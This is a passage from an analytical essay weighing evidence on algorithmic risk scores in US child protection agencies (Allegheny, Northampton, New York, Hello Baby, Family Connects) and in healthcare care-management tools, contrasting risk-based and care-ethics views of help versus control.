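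Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but did not find those in between useful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and added, "I don't know what that means." The screen showed the chance of removal at each score, so the team could have agreed on a threshold, but nobody in the recordings suggested one.

Workers accepted a score when it supported the team's decision and looked for faults in the tool when it did not. One team had decided not to investigate a case of possible neglect that had a score of 19. A worker argued that the score left out important details, including that the boy did not seem malnourished, that he was given soap, "even if it's small pieces", and that he had eventually made it home from school. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 20 prompted a worker to say that "somebody needs to" talk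 to the family, and the team passed a new allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already reviewing the child's case.

Some of the workers' objections were sound. The model had no information that a divorce had just set off a parent's drinking, and a 19 could reflect problems that the agency had already investigated. This is the knowledge of particulars that care ethicists value. But workers also guessed. They had three hours of training, some admitted that they had not read the materials, and some assumed that the score included parents' criminal records, which it did not. More worryingly, Eiermann and colleagues never saw them question a score they agreed with. Meehl allowed an expert to overrule a formula on learning of an exceptional fact, such as a broken leg, but someone who looks for exceptions only when they disagree with the formula will find too many.

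The recordings do not show whether the teams were right, because the researchers did not track what happened to the children. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew they were being recorded. The trial in Douglas County was larger, but the pandemic disrupted it, and it was still too small to detect effects on children.

Eiermann and colleagues found no link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72) and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. Grimon and Mills' results suggest caution about that conclusion. The teams they studied did not investigate high scorers more often either, yet they seem to have made better choices about which cases to investigate. A score could influence a team's discussion without making the team more likely to investigate high scorers.

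When workers see the score may also matter. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the team heard the allegation, looked at the score, and then deliberated. In Douglas County, workers decided first and looked at the score afterwards, when it could do little except confirm or contradict their decision. Seeing the score early could help a team ask better questions, but it could also anchor them to the number. No trial has compared the two orders, and an agency could do so cheaply.

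The effects of a score may not last. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive kind of assessment for the families they did follow up. These effects were small and faded over time, and higher-risk cases showed no similar effect. Even so, some low-risk families avoided an intrusion, which is a benefit on both views.

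Experienced workers may also use a score differently from new ones. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even in similar cases, so their independence did not necessarily make them more accurate. Staff turnover in child protection is high. A trial in which experienced workers correct the model's mistakes can't show how well successors who learned the job using a score will correct them.

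Some evidence suggests that screeners in Allegheny kept using their own judgement. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in a study summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues, examined the period when a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. Presumably they saw that the score did not fit what they knew about the family.

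### Racial disparities in Allegheny

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child protection agency involve a Black child. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Researchers later calculated the scores these children would have received. Among children with the same score, the gap was 6 points.

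Rittenhouse and colleagues studied reports from 2010 to 2020 to find out whether the tool changed this. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in another:

effect on the gap = (change for Black children) − (change for white children).

If screeners had become more cautious about everyone, both rates would have risen together and the subtraction would have removed the change. The method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the tool, and the earlier data were consistent with this. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points.

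However, a gap can narrow in more than one way. The table shows two possibilities, and its figures are invented except for the 11-point gap and the 3.3-point reduction.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| After: fewer Black children investigated | 46.7% | 39% | 7.7 points |
| After: more white children investigated | 50% | 42.3% | 7.7 points |

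In the first case, the agency spares some Black families an investigation. In the second, it spares no one and investigates more white families. That could still be an improvement if screeners had been overlooking white children in danger. Most of the change in Allegheny occurred among high-risk reports, where the software defaults to an investigation, which suggests that extra investigations of high-risk white children account for at least part of the change.

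The tool also appears to have nearly halved the racial gap in removals from home within three months, reducing it by about 1.7 percentage points. The researchers checked this result using reports that state law required the county to investigate. The tool could not affect whether these reports went to an investigator, so a similar change among them would have suggested another cause. The check supported the finding, though the county had deleted the relevant records from before 2015.

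The researchers also found that screeners varied less in how differently they treated Black and white children, which fits the argument for a common standard. They concluded that false alarms and missed cases had become less frequent for both groups. But they judged this by whether the agency later removed the child, so the finding depends on those removals being justified. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also have a stake in the result. Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed in their 2023 draft that Allegheny County had contracted the two to build the tool, although the county did not commission the study.

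### Is the tool measuring danger or past surveillance?

A broader criticism of these tools, which a smaller racial gap does not answer, is that they treat past contact with public services as a sign of danger. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Allegheny's tool treats parenting while poor as poor parenting. Washington (2026) similarly argues in *Calculated Risks* that such models use racially stratified data in systems already shaped by surveillance and inequality.

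The criticism is partly right. Leaving race out of a model, as the Colorado developers did, does not remove differences in how often people report families of different races. An investigation also adds to a family's record, so it could raise the score workers see after the next call, even if the investigator found nothing wrong. Grimon and Mills estimate that relying on the score alone would have increased investigations of poorer families.

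But the score also contains information about children's health. In the control group, where no team saw the scores, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment. A family's history can reflect both closer surveillance and real danger. Workers without a score are also an important comparison, because they can see the same history and may have prejudices of their own.

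The tools do not always increase intervention in minority families. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, examined 121 counties in eight states. Where agencies used such tools during investigations, the number of children with confirmed maltreatment fell by around 1%, mainly among low-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Workers may have made fewer unjustified findings, or they may have missed some real maltreatment, and we cannot tell which from the agencies' own decisions.

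### Do more placements count as success?

The same problem affects a newer trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months. The researchers randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw the score, the agency gave the highest-risk children more services and placed more of them in foster care, but little changed for lower-risk children. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

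Here, unlike in Colorado, the score led the agency to do more for high-scoring children. If those children were in serious danger, the score served its purpose. But a foster care placement is also one of the gravest things an agency can do to a family, so more placements are not a benefit in themselves. On the risk-based view, each one is justified only if it prevents more harm than the separation causes.

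The fall in later reports is encouraging but a limited measure of safety. Some of the fall may follow directly from the placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom people were reporting. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in later reports even though hospital visits fell, and concluded that reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare. Hospital records from Northampton would make the case stronger.

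Studies of foster care have reached different conclusions about whether it helps children. Joseph Doyle (2007) compared children in Illinois whose cases had gone to stricter or more lenient investigators. Children whom only some investigators would have removed tended to have better outcomes when they stayed at home, including fewer teenage births and higher earnings. Using a similar method in Michigan, Max Gross and Jason Baron (2022) found that placement made children safer and improved their schooling, and that most of them later returned to their parents. So the value of Northampton's extra placements depends on the quality of local foster care and on what the agency did for the parents while their children were in it.

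The choice of measure can make a tool look good by definition. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) evaluated the first version of Allegheny's tool. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action afterwards, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. An agency could therefore score well on the first measure by acting on weak evidence, and on the second because neighbours had given up calling.

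The risk is greatest when the score is designed to predict removal, as in Allegheny. Suppose 48 of every 100 children with the top score would normally enter foster care. If the score makes staff more anxious and they place 55, the top score will look like a better predictor of removal in a later check, whether or not the seven extra placements protected anyone. Allegheny reduces this risk by hiding the score from investigators.

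A care ethicist could accept some of the new placements, since a child may need to leave a violent home immediately. But after removing her, the agency would still be responsible for finding her a home where she is safe and can stay in touch with her brother, and for helping her mother with the problem that led to the removal. The increase in services in Northampton might reflect this kind of help, or it might consist largely of compulsory classes and drug tests. To find out, the agency would need to know what each family needed and whether they received it.

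### What the families would say

The trials contain little information of this kind. Grimon and Mills measured hospital visits, Rittenhouse and colleagues measured investigations and removals, and Baron and colleagues measured placements, services and later reports. None of these outcomes shows whether parents understood why someone had come to their door, thought the investigator had listened to them, or got the help they considered most urgent. A mother who stops telling her doctor about her depression because she fears another investigation would not appear in these measures either.

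This omission matters because Tronto emphasizes responsiveness. Hospital records can show that a child has not broken an arm, but not that she has enough to eat or has stopped being afraid. The trials did not test this part of the care ethicist's argument, so they do not refute it.

Outsiders can hardly fill the gap. When the Associated Press investigated Allegheny's tool, it could not identify a single family that the algorithm had marked for mandatory investigation, because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed. But the agency knows which families it visited, and it could let independent researchers interview a random sample of parents and older children without passing their answers to caseworkers. Many of the families it decides not to investigate never learn that anyone reported them, so surveying that group would itself be an intrusion.

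Parents' answers would need careful interpretation. An abusive father may resent an investigation that saved his daughter, and a frightened mother may praise a caseworker who can ask a judge to take her children. But their accounts could reveal needs that no record contains. They would be especially useful for judging Northampton's additional services, since a parent may accept a service to get help or only because refusing seems dangerous.

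## When does an offer of help become control?

Agencies that investigate families often describe their work as care. The NYC Administration for Children's Services (2025) can question children, check their bodies for injuries and take them from their parents. It says in its strategic priorities that it is "building a more flexible and responsive system", and responsiveness is one of the values in Tronto's account of care. If an agency can adopt the vocabulary of care ethics and keep all its powers, the care-based framing may make it easier to excuse surveillance and paternalism (overriding people's wishes for their own good). An official who thinks of a home visit as help may never count it as a possible harm, as a risk manager would have to.

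Katie Valdez, a mother in New York, experienced both protection and intrusion. In 2022 she told the father of her two youngest children to leave and obtained an order of protection against him. According to her account in *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026), caseworkers from the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) then came to her home repeatedly for more than a year, sometimes in the middle of the night, and searched her children's bodies for signs of abuse. Her former partner later pleaded guilty to filing false reports. Valdez is suing the city and says the caseworkers knew the allegations were false. ACS replied that state law requires it to assess the home after every report, even one that may be malicious.

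### Dorothy Roberts on "family policing"

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, in *Building a World Without Family Policing*, argues that such cases are no accident. In the Boston Review interview *The Benevolent Terror of the Child Welfare System*, she says that when someone reports a family, the agency treats the report as an accusation, investigates the parents, may monitor them for years and sometimes takes their children. Bad housing is a common reason for accusing parents of neglect. Caseworkers can order therapy and parenting classes, but they cannot provide a better home.

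Roberts traces this pattern to the sale of enslaved people's children and the removal of Native American children to boarding schools. She concludes that the system's founders designed it to control Black, Native and poor families, and that it still does. Because the public sees it as benevolent, it escapes the criticism that police forces receive. She would abolish it and spend the money on housing, income support and voluntary help.

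In one of Roberts' examples, Jornell, a pregnant Black woman in Chicago, joined a family support programme at the hospital where she received prenatal care, so the hospital's social workers knew her before her son was born. By Roberts' account, the hospital's scrutiny of her as a mother led to her son's removal for alleged medical neglect. "The intervention was supposed to assist me to be a family," Jornell said. Roberts gives only the mother's side. Even so, people who come to help a family also observe it, and they may report what they see.

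Figures from New York support part of her argument. Nearly half of the city's Black children will face an investigation by age 18, according to a report by Legal Aid Society lawyers, described in Gothamist's *'Deeply traumatic'* (2025). Most reports to ACS are unfounded, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The agency must therefore be investigating many families unnecessarily.

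Her claim that reform has made no substantial difference is weaker. By ACS's own figures, New York had nearly 45,000 children in foster care in the 1990s and has fewer than 6,500 now, although a Black child is still 13 times as likely as a white child to be removed. Child Welfare Monitor's *Torn apart* (2022), a review of Roberts' book of that name, accepts some of her criticisms but calls her history and data misleading. Her alternative also doesn't fully answer the hardest cases. Better housing and income would probably prevent a lot of neglect and some violence, but Joshua DeShaney needed somebody with the power to take him away from his father.

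### New York City's predictive models

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses six predictive tools, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The oldest still in use under its original name dates from 2018. On about the tenth day of an investigation, it estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. A quality assurance unit can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, so it reviews those with the highest estimates.

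The agency presents this as a check on its own staff. Reviewers look for steps that an investigator has missed. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score, and the model's only role in decisions about services or removal is to select which cases are reviewed.

Critics describe the same review from the family's side. The Markup found that it can lead to more interviews, home visits and calls to teachers, and that ACS tells neither the family nor its lawyer that an algorithm selected the case. The version The Markup investigated used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the number of calls about a child. A malicious caller like Valdez's former partner could therefore raise a family's score. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) adds that past contact with ACS counted even when investigators had found no abuse or neglect.

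An internal audit obtained by The Markup gives some support to each side. It acknowledged that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" and that geography could act as a partial proxy for race. It also said that, because severe harm is rare, the predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". But the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one. If ACS can review only a few thousand cases, even an inaccurate model may be a better way to choose them than those criteria.

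The model was originally trained on cases from 2013 and 2014, but ACS has since retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The city's report does not list the current variables, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model still uses neighbourhood.

It is also unclear whether the extra reviews protect anyone. A spokesperson told The Markup that ACS had not studied their effect on the outcome of cases and that an experiment was not feasible. The second claim is hard to accept, since Northampton County randomised whether supervisors saw a score. ACS could also compare families just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be very similar except for the review.

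Four of the six tools score families who are already receiving prevention services, which aim to keep children safely at home. The Social Science Research Council dates this kind of scoring to 2017. One model, introduced in 2025, scores each child about 100 days after a service begins. It predicts whether an investigator will find credible evidence of abuse or neglect within two years. Managers use it to decide which families' planning meetings an ACS specialist should attend. The agency says this supports "family voice in decision-making". But these families asked for help, or at least accepted it, and the agency that might later investigate them is estimating the chance of a finding against them.

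Another tool leads to something families are more likely to want. It predicts which of them will apply for a homeless shelter, and ACS uses the predictions to help decide whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers. A service provider then meets the family to discuss its needs. The data come from the same child welfare records, so the main difference is what the agency does with the prediction.

### Hello Baby: scoring newborns to offer help

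Officials in Allegheny County tried to separate help from investigation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) reports that almost 80% of deaths and near-deaths from abuse or neglect between 2009 and 2016 involved children under three. In about half of those cases, nobody had reported a problem beforehand. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores calls to the hotline, so it cannot help children nobody has called about. In September 2020 the county therefore launched Hello Baby, which offers some support to all parents of newborns and intensive support to a few.

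Parents can ask for the intensive support, a doctor or community organisation can refer them, or a model can select them, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020). To build the model, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues linked the birth records of 52,520 babies to records of their parents and siblings in child protection, homelessness services and criminal justice (*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, 2025). They left out health records because the county had these only for people with publicly funded care. They trained the model to predict removal from home before the child's third birthday.

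The county runs the model about six weeks after each birth. The 5% of families with the highest scores enter the Priority tier. Others with fairly high scores enter the Family Support tier, and everyone else is in the Universal tier.

Of every 1,000 babies in the historical data, about 18 entered foster care by the age of three. The 50 babies with the highest scores included about 10 of those 18. The scores predict removal much better than poverty or the mother's youth would, but 40 of the 50 families kept their children, and eight of the 18 children who were removed had lower scores.

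Vaithianathan and colleagues argue that a false alarm is unlikely to harm a family here and mainly wastes a scarce place. That is reasonable as long as the offer carries no threat. But if caseworkers came to treat the Priority tier as a warning, four in five of the families under suspicion would have kept their children anyway.

Parents receive a leaflet and an opt-out postcard at the hospital, and the county scores them unless they object. The county asked two outside experts to review the ethics of the plan, and answered their recommendations one by one in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago, pointed out that such passive consent is appropriate only when the risk is minimal and written consent is impractical. She asked whether the county's institutional review board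 had approved it. The county replied that it had no such board, and that being scored does not commit a family to anything.

NCCPR (2022), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, argues that the opt-out design fails the ethical criteria in one of the county's own reviews. The criticism is fair about the data, because the county searches parents' records before anyone offers them the service, even though they can decline it at any point. A mother who has just given birth may well overlook a postcard.

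The county promised that it would never use the scores in decisions about investigations, that service providers would not see them, and that refusing help would not affect a family's child welfare case. It conceded that a caseworker might guess a family's risk from the services the family used, but said this was less of a problem because families could also enter the programme in other ways.

*Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, by the other reviewer, Michael Veale (2019), has a section on function creep, the gradual spread of a system to new uses. Veale recommended deleting scores that no longer had a planned use and looking for ways to make a binding public pledge about the system's purpose. The county keeps the scores permanently for research. Its only response on the binding pledge was that a local task force would examine such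 issues.

According to NCCPR (2019), an earlier ethics review had approved the county's hotline tool partly on the understanding that it would not be applied to every child at birth. Within a few years, the county was scoring newborns for Hello Baby. This was already some reason for concern, although Hello Baby uses a different model for a gentler purpose.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

*Hello Baby: Implementing and Adapting a Prevention Initiative* (Lery and Benatar, 2026), one of two evaluations presented in January 2026, found that by 2023 outreach staff were reaching 79% of Priority families, and 41% of those reached chose to enrol. Of those who enrolled, 36% used further services, mainly case management and help with basic needs. That is about 12% of all Priority families (0.79 × 0.41 × 0.36). Lery and Benatar also held focus groups with 40 parents, but their summary does not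 report what the parents thought.

*Hello Baby: Reducing Contact with Child Protective Services* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) found strong evidence that investigations and substantiated investigations had become less frequent among children born since the programme began, but no such evidence for foster care placements.

These results compare the county with its own past, not with similar families who received no offer. Other changes after 2020, including the pandemic, may explain some of the decline, and Huhr and colleagues say that a stronger causal claim would require the effect to last. The result for placements is disappointing because the model predicts removal. Fewer investigations would still benefit families, provided that children were at least as safe as before.

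### Family Connects: a nurse for every newborn

Some people object to selecting families at all. AISP's *Ethical considerations in predictive analytics* (2019), a set of slides about scoring families for voluntary help, lists as its first concern that "all services should be universal". Family Connects, which began in Durham County, North Carolina, works this way. A nurse offers to visit every family with a newborn, and no model scores anyone.

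The nurse makes one to three visits and discusses 12 subjects with the parents, from feeding and childcare to money, depression and drug use. She rates each from 1 (no help needed) to 4 (an emergency, which occurs in fewer than 1% of cases). She gives advice herself for a 2 and connects the family to a local service for a 3. Four weeks after the last visit, programme staff phone to ask whether the parents were satisfied and whether the referrals worked, which is responsiveness in Tronto's terms.

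*Effect of a Universal Postpartum Nurse Home Visiting Program on Child Maltreatment* (Goodman, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that included all 4,777 births to county residents over 18 months. The program offered nurse home visits to families of the 2,327 babies born on even dates, but not to families of the 2,450 born on odd dates. The researchers followed a random sample of 531 families until the children were five.

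Children in the group offered visits had 27 investigations per 100 children, compared with 44 in the control group. This 39% difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). The share of children investigated at least once differed less (17.7% compared with 21.8%), so repeated investigations of the same children account for much of the gap.

The result was statistically stronger for emergency medical care, with 33% fewer emergency visits and nights in hospital (227 per 100 children compared with 338, p = 0.001). But more than half of the difference came from 70 children who had been born early, underweight or with complications. Among the other children, the reduction was about 17%. Families in the follow-up sample were also more likely than others to have completed the visits, so the trial may overstate the benefit for the whole county.

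A second randomised trial makes the findings more credible. *Effect of a Community Agency–Administered Nurse Home Visitation Program on Program Use* (Dodge, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme reached 76% of families, and it also found fewer investigations. Dodge helped create the programme, so a trial by independent researchers would be valuable. By 2025 the programme had spread across 22 states, according to *Promoting Long-Term Parent and Caregiver Mental Health Through Universal Postnatal Nurse Home Visiting*.

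### A few families or all of them?

The table shows how many families each programme would involve in a county with 1,000 births. It applies the enrolment rates from the Hello Baby evaluation and the Durham trial.

| | Hello Baby, Priority tier | Family Connects |
|---|---|---|
| Offered this help | 50 | 1,000 |
| Enrolled or booked a visit | about 16 | about 800 |
| Went on to use further services | about 6 | about 250 |

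Family Connects reaches far more people, but most need only a little help. The average participating family had about one and a half visits. The program costs $500 to $700 per birth, or $500,000 to $700,000 for 1,000 births. The same money would provide $10,000 to $14,000 for each of the 50 Priority families if it were spent only on them. If the aim is to prevent removals, and a family needs drug treatment and a new home, there is a good case for concentrating the money on those families.

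That case depends on the intensive help working, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the model's cost-effectiveness assumes the help works. *Family Connects New Orleans* cites health care savings of $3 for every $1 spent on Family Connects, but Goodman and colleagues say that a comprehensive study of its costs and benefits is still needed.

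A nurse also learns things that the records do not contain. Daro noted that Hello Baby's model had no variables for a parent's current psychological health, access to health care or support from friends and relatives. Nurses in Durham asked about many of these things directly. But nearly a third of families there did not complete the programme, and high-risk families are generally harder to enrol in such schemes. Hello Baby's outreach workers can keep trying to reach the families most likely to be missed, though a parent may start to feel pressured after several attempts.

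The universal offer does better on consent and stigma. Parents in Durham gave written consent before the programme assessed them, and a nurse's visit implied nothing about them because the programme offered one to everyone. Hello Baby's staff may insult parents by explaining that a computer picked out their family, but parents cannot give informed consent without that explanation. Daro advised the county to explain how it had selected each family, and the county said it would test the wording.

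A county could combine the two by sending a nurse to every family and reserving intensive help for those where the nurse and parents identify serious needs. A model would then be useful mainly for checking whether the nurses were missing high-risk families.

### Is the recipient's verdict enough?

Care theorists can reply to Roberts that an agency does not provide care just by claiming to, because responsiveness requires letting the people the agency is meant to help judge whether it has.

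This test correctly distinguishes some cases. The Bronx Defenders (2025), an organisation that represents parents in New York, quotes the complaint "ACS criminalizes, it doesn't support." Such an organisation hears mainly from parents in conflict with the agency, but The Markup reports that ACS staff made similar criticisms in a draft report the agency commissioned. By contrast, *Use of Social Determinants of Health Screening among Primary Health Care Nurses*, a review that covers the Durham trial, reports that 99% of participants in Durham would recommend the nurse visits.

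But what people say about an offer of help is informative only if they can answer safely. Karlena Hamblin, whom The Markup interviewed, lost her son to foster care in 2017 and now has weekly visits from ACS about her baby daughter. She described herself as "programmed to be scared". If a caseworker asked her whether the visits were helpful, she would have every reason to say yes, even if they weren't. ACS's reported 20% increase in families using services is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some families may have found the services useful, while others may have feared the consequences of refusing.

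A parent's verdict on the help can also come too late. Jornell joined her programme willingly, but by the time she called it an "entanglement" she could no longer leave. A newborn, whose safety may be the reason for the offer, cannot give a verdict at all. Responsiveness is necessary for care, but it does not by itself rule out control. Whether an offer of help becomes control depends on what happens to a parent who says no.

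### Conditions a sceptic could check

An offer of help can be tested without knowing anyone's motives. Parents must be free to refuse, which means they understand the offer and can decline both the help and the use of their data. A county could publish how many parents opt out at each stage and ask a random sample of new parents whether they knew about the scoring. In Hello Baby, 59% of the Priority families that staff reached did not enrol, so refusing the service is clearly possible. It is less certain that parents know they can refuse the scoring. In New York, nobody tells families about their scores, so they have little chance to refuse them.

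Refusing must also carry no penalty. An outside auditor could check whether families who declined were later investigated more often than families with the same score who accepted. A difference would not prove retaliation, because families in trouble may be more likely to decline, but repeated reports by the programme's own staff soon after refusals would be strong evidence of it. Accepting help can carry a penalty too, as Jornell's case suggests. Staff who see a child in serious danger will still have to report it, and parents should know this before they let anyone in. The Durham trial's results are somewhat reassuring, because families offered visits had no more investigations than the control group and probably fewer.

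The score must never be reused for enforcement. This can easily happen, as it did in Chicago, where officials used the scores from a police list for both social services and tougher prosecution. A promise from the department that runs both Hello Baby and child protection investigations offers some protection, but a legal ban, a deletion date and access logs open to an outside auditor would offer more. The model that ACS uses for planning meetings would fail this condition unless the agency kept its scores away from investigators.

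Finally, the help has to exist. An agency can report how long families wait and how many referrals lead to a service. In Durham, 579 of 730 referred families had connected with at least one service four weeks later. New York's 100 vouchers do help, but only a few families. In Allegheny, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that officials were still designing a programme to meet the needs of the families their model had identified. Until a county has suitable help to offer the families it identifies, it has only a list of parents it considers dangerous.

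An investigation after a credible report of violence cannot meet these conditions, because a violent parent must not be free to refuse it. The investigation may still be justified, but it is coercion, and so requires evidence, notice and access to a lawyer. When an agency calls it support, it is harder for parents to see that they need these protections.

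## Healthcare: should a system measure cost, risk or need?

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, in which a nurse phones patients with several chronic illnesses, helps them keep appointments and sorts out their prescriptions. Patients can decline without being penalised or investigated. Hospitals cannot offer a nurse to everyone, so they often use software to choose which patients to call. If the software's target variable is a poor stand-in for need, some of the sickest patients will never be called.

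### A score that predicted spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial tool of this kind at a large teaching hospital. They had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients whose scores were in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored lower but was still in the top 45%, the hospital asked their doctor to consider a referral.

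The tool used diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's healthcare over the coming year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. However, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

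An accurate forecast can do this, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital predicts every patient's yearly costs correctly and offers help to anyone whose predicted costs are at least $12,000. If each chronic illness adds $3,000 to a white patient's costs and $2,400 to a Black patient's, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses (12,000/3,000) and a Black patient with five (12,000/2,400).

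Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how a different choice would change who qualified. They first simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses the hospital had already recorded, whereas a working tool would have to predict them.

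They then trained three new models on the same records and changed only the target variable. About 12% of the patients in the study were Black.

| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The second test better indicates what a hospital could achieve by replacing its model, and the Black share still nearly doubles in that test. Doctors' referrals had corrected only a small part of the gap, much less than changing the target would have. This is evidence against relying on clinicians to notice what a score leaves out, at least when the score determines which patients they are asked to consider.

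### What happened to the tool

The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

News reports identified the tool as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. New York State's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and colleagues published a guide to auditing similar tools, in which the first step is to compare what the organisation ideally wants to predict with what the model does predict. A federal rule adopted in 2024 requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce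 the risk of discrimination from such software. Hospitals rarely publish what their tools predict, so it is hard to know how many have stopped using tools that predict cost.

### A measurement error or the wrong purpose?

On one reading, this was a technical mistake. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care affects costs, that compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This is conjecture, since Obermeyer's team studied records, not what staff knew. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* offers one method for finding such errors and tries it on models that predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital.

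A defender of the risk-based view can also argue that Obermeyer's study was risk management of a high standard, and that the researchers didn't need care ethics to do it. They identified a harm (sick patients missing out on help), measured who suffered it and tested a remedy that removed most of it.

The weakness of this defence is that the tool would have passed an ordinary test, in which a developer checks a model against its own target variable. The scores predicted cost well, and equally well for Black and white patients. To find the problem, someone had to compare the scores with illness, which the model was never meant to predict. The EU's requirement to define metrics in advance would not have helped if the developer had chosen the wrong one.

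On the other reading, cost was a natural target for the people paying for the tool. The patients in the study were covered by insurance contracts under which the hospital gained or lost money depending on how much their care cost. In such contracts, "risk" means the payer's financial risk, not danger to the patient or from the software. If a hospital buys a tool to find expensive patients and the tool finds them, the hospital has made no measurement error. A care ethicist would say that the hospital started from its own needs and assumed that the patients' needs were the same.

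Both readings are partly right. The first explains how to repair the tool, and the second helps explain why so many organisations used it for years without noticing a problem. The developer's willingness to change the score suggests that the fault was not wholly deliberate. Cost also has some merit as a stand-in for need, because seriously ill people tend to have high bills, and a programme that prevents hospital stays can pay for more nurses.

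The number of chronic illnesses is not the same as need either. A patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses to count, so the better model still depends on access to care. A man with five well-controlled conditions and an attentive daughter may need the nurse less than a man with two who lives alone and can't read the labels on his medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that the programme would ideally find the people it would help most, meaning those with the largest treatment effect. They assumed that these would be the people with the greatest health needs, but the READI trial in Chicago suggests that this is not always true.

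### nH Predict and the end of nursing home stays

UnitedHealth also owns naviHealth, whose software is the subject of a dispute over limiting care. Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer to provide their Medicare benefits. After a hospital stay, they may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

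There are good reasons to want such an estimate. Medicare generally pays nursing homes by the day, which gives them an incentive to keep patients longer. Most people would rather recover at home if they safely can, and an estimate could help a family arrange a ramp or a home carer in time.

An insurer can harm patients by treating the estimate as a limit. Suppose three patients look alike in the records and the tool predicts 20 days for each, but they need 12, 20 and 28 days. The prediction is right on average, but an insurer that stops paying after day 20 deprives the third patient of eight days of necessary care. Past stays are also an imperfect target for prediction, because some earlier patients will have gone home when their coverage ended rather than when they were ready.

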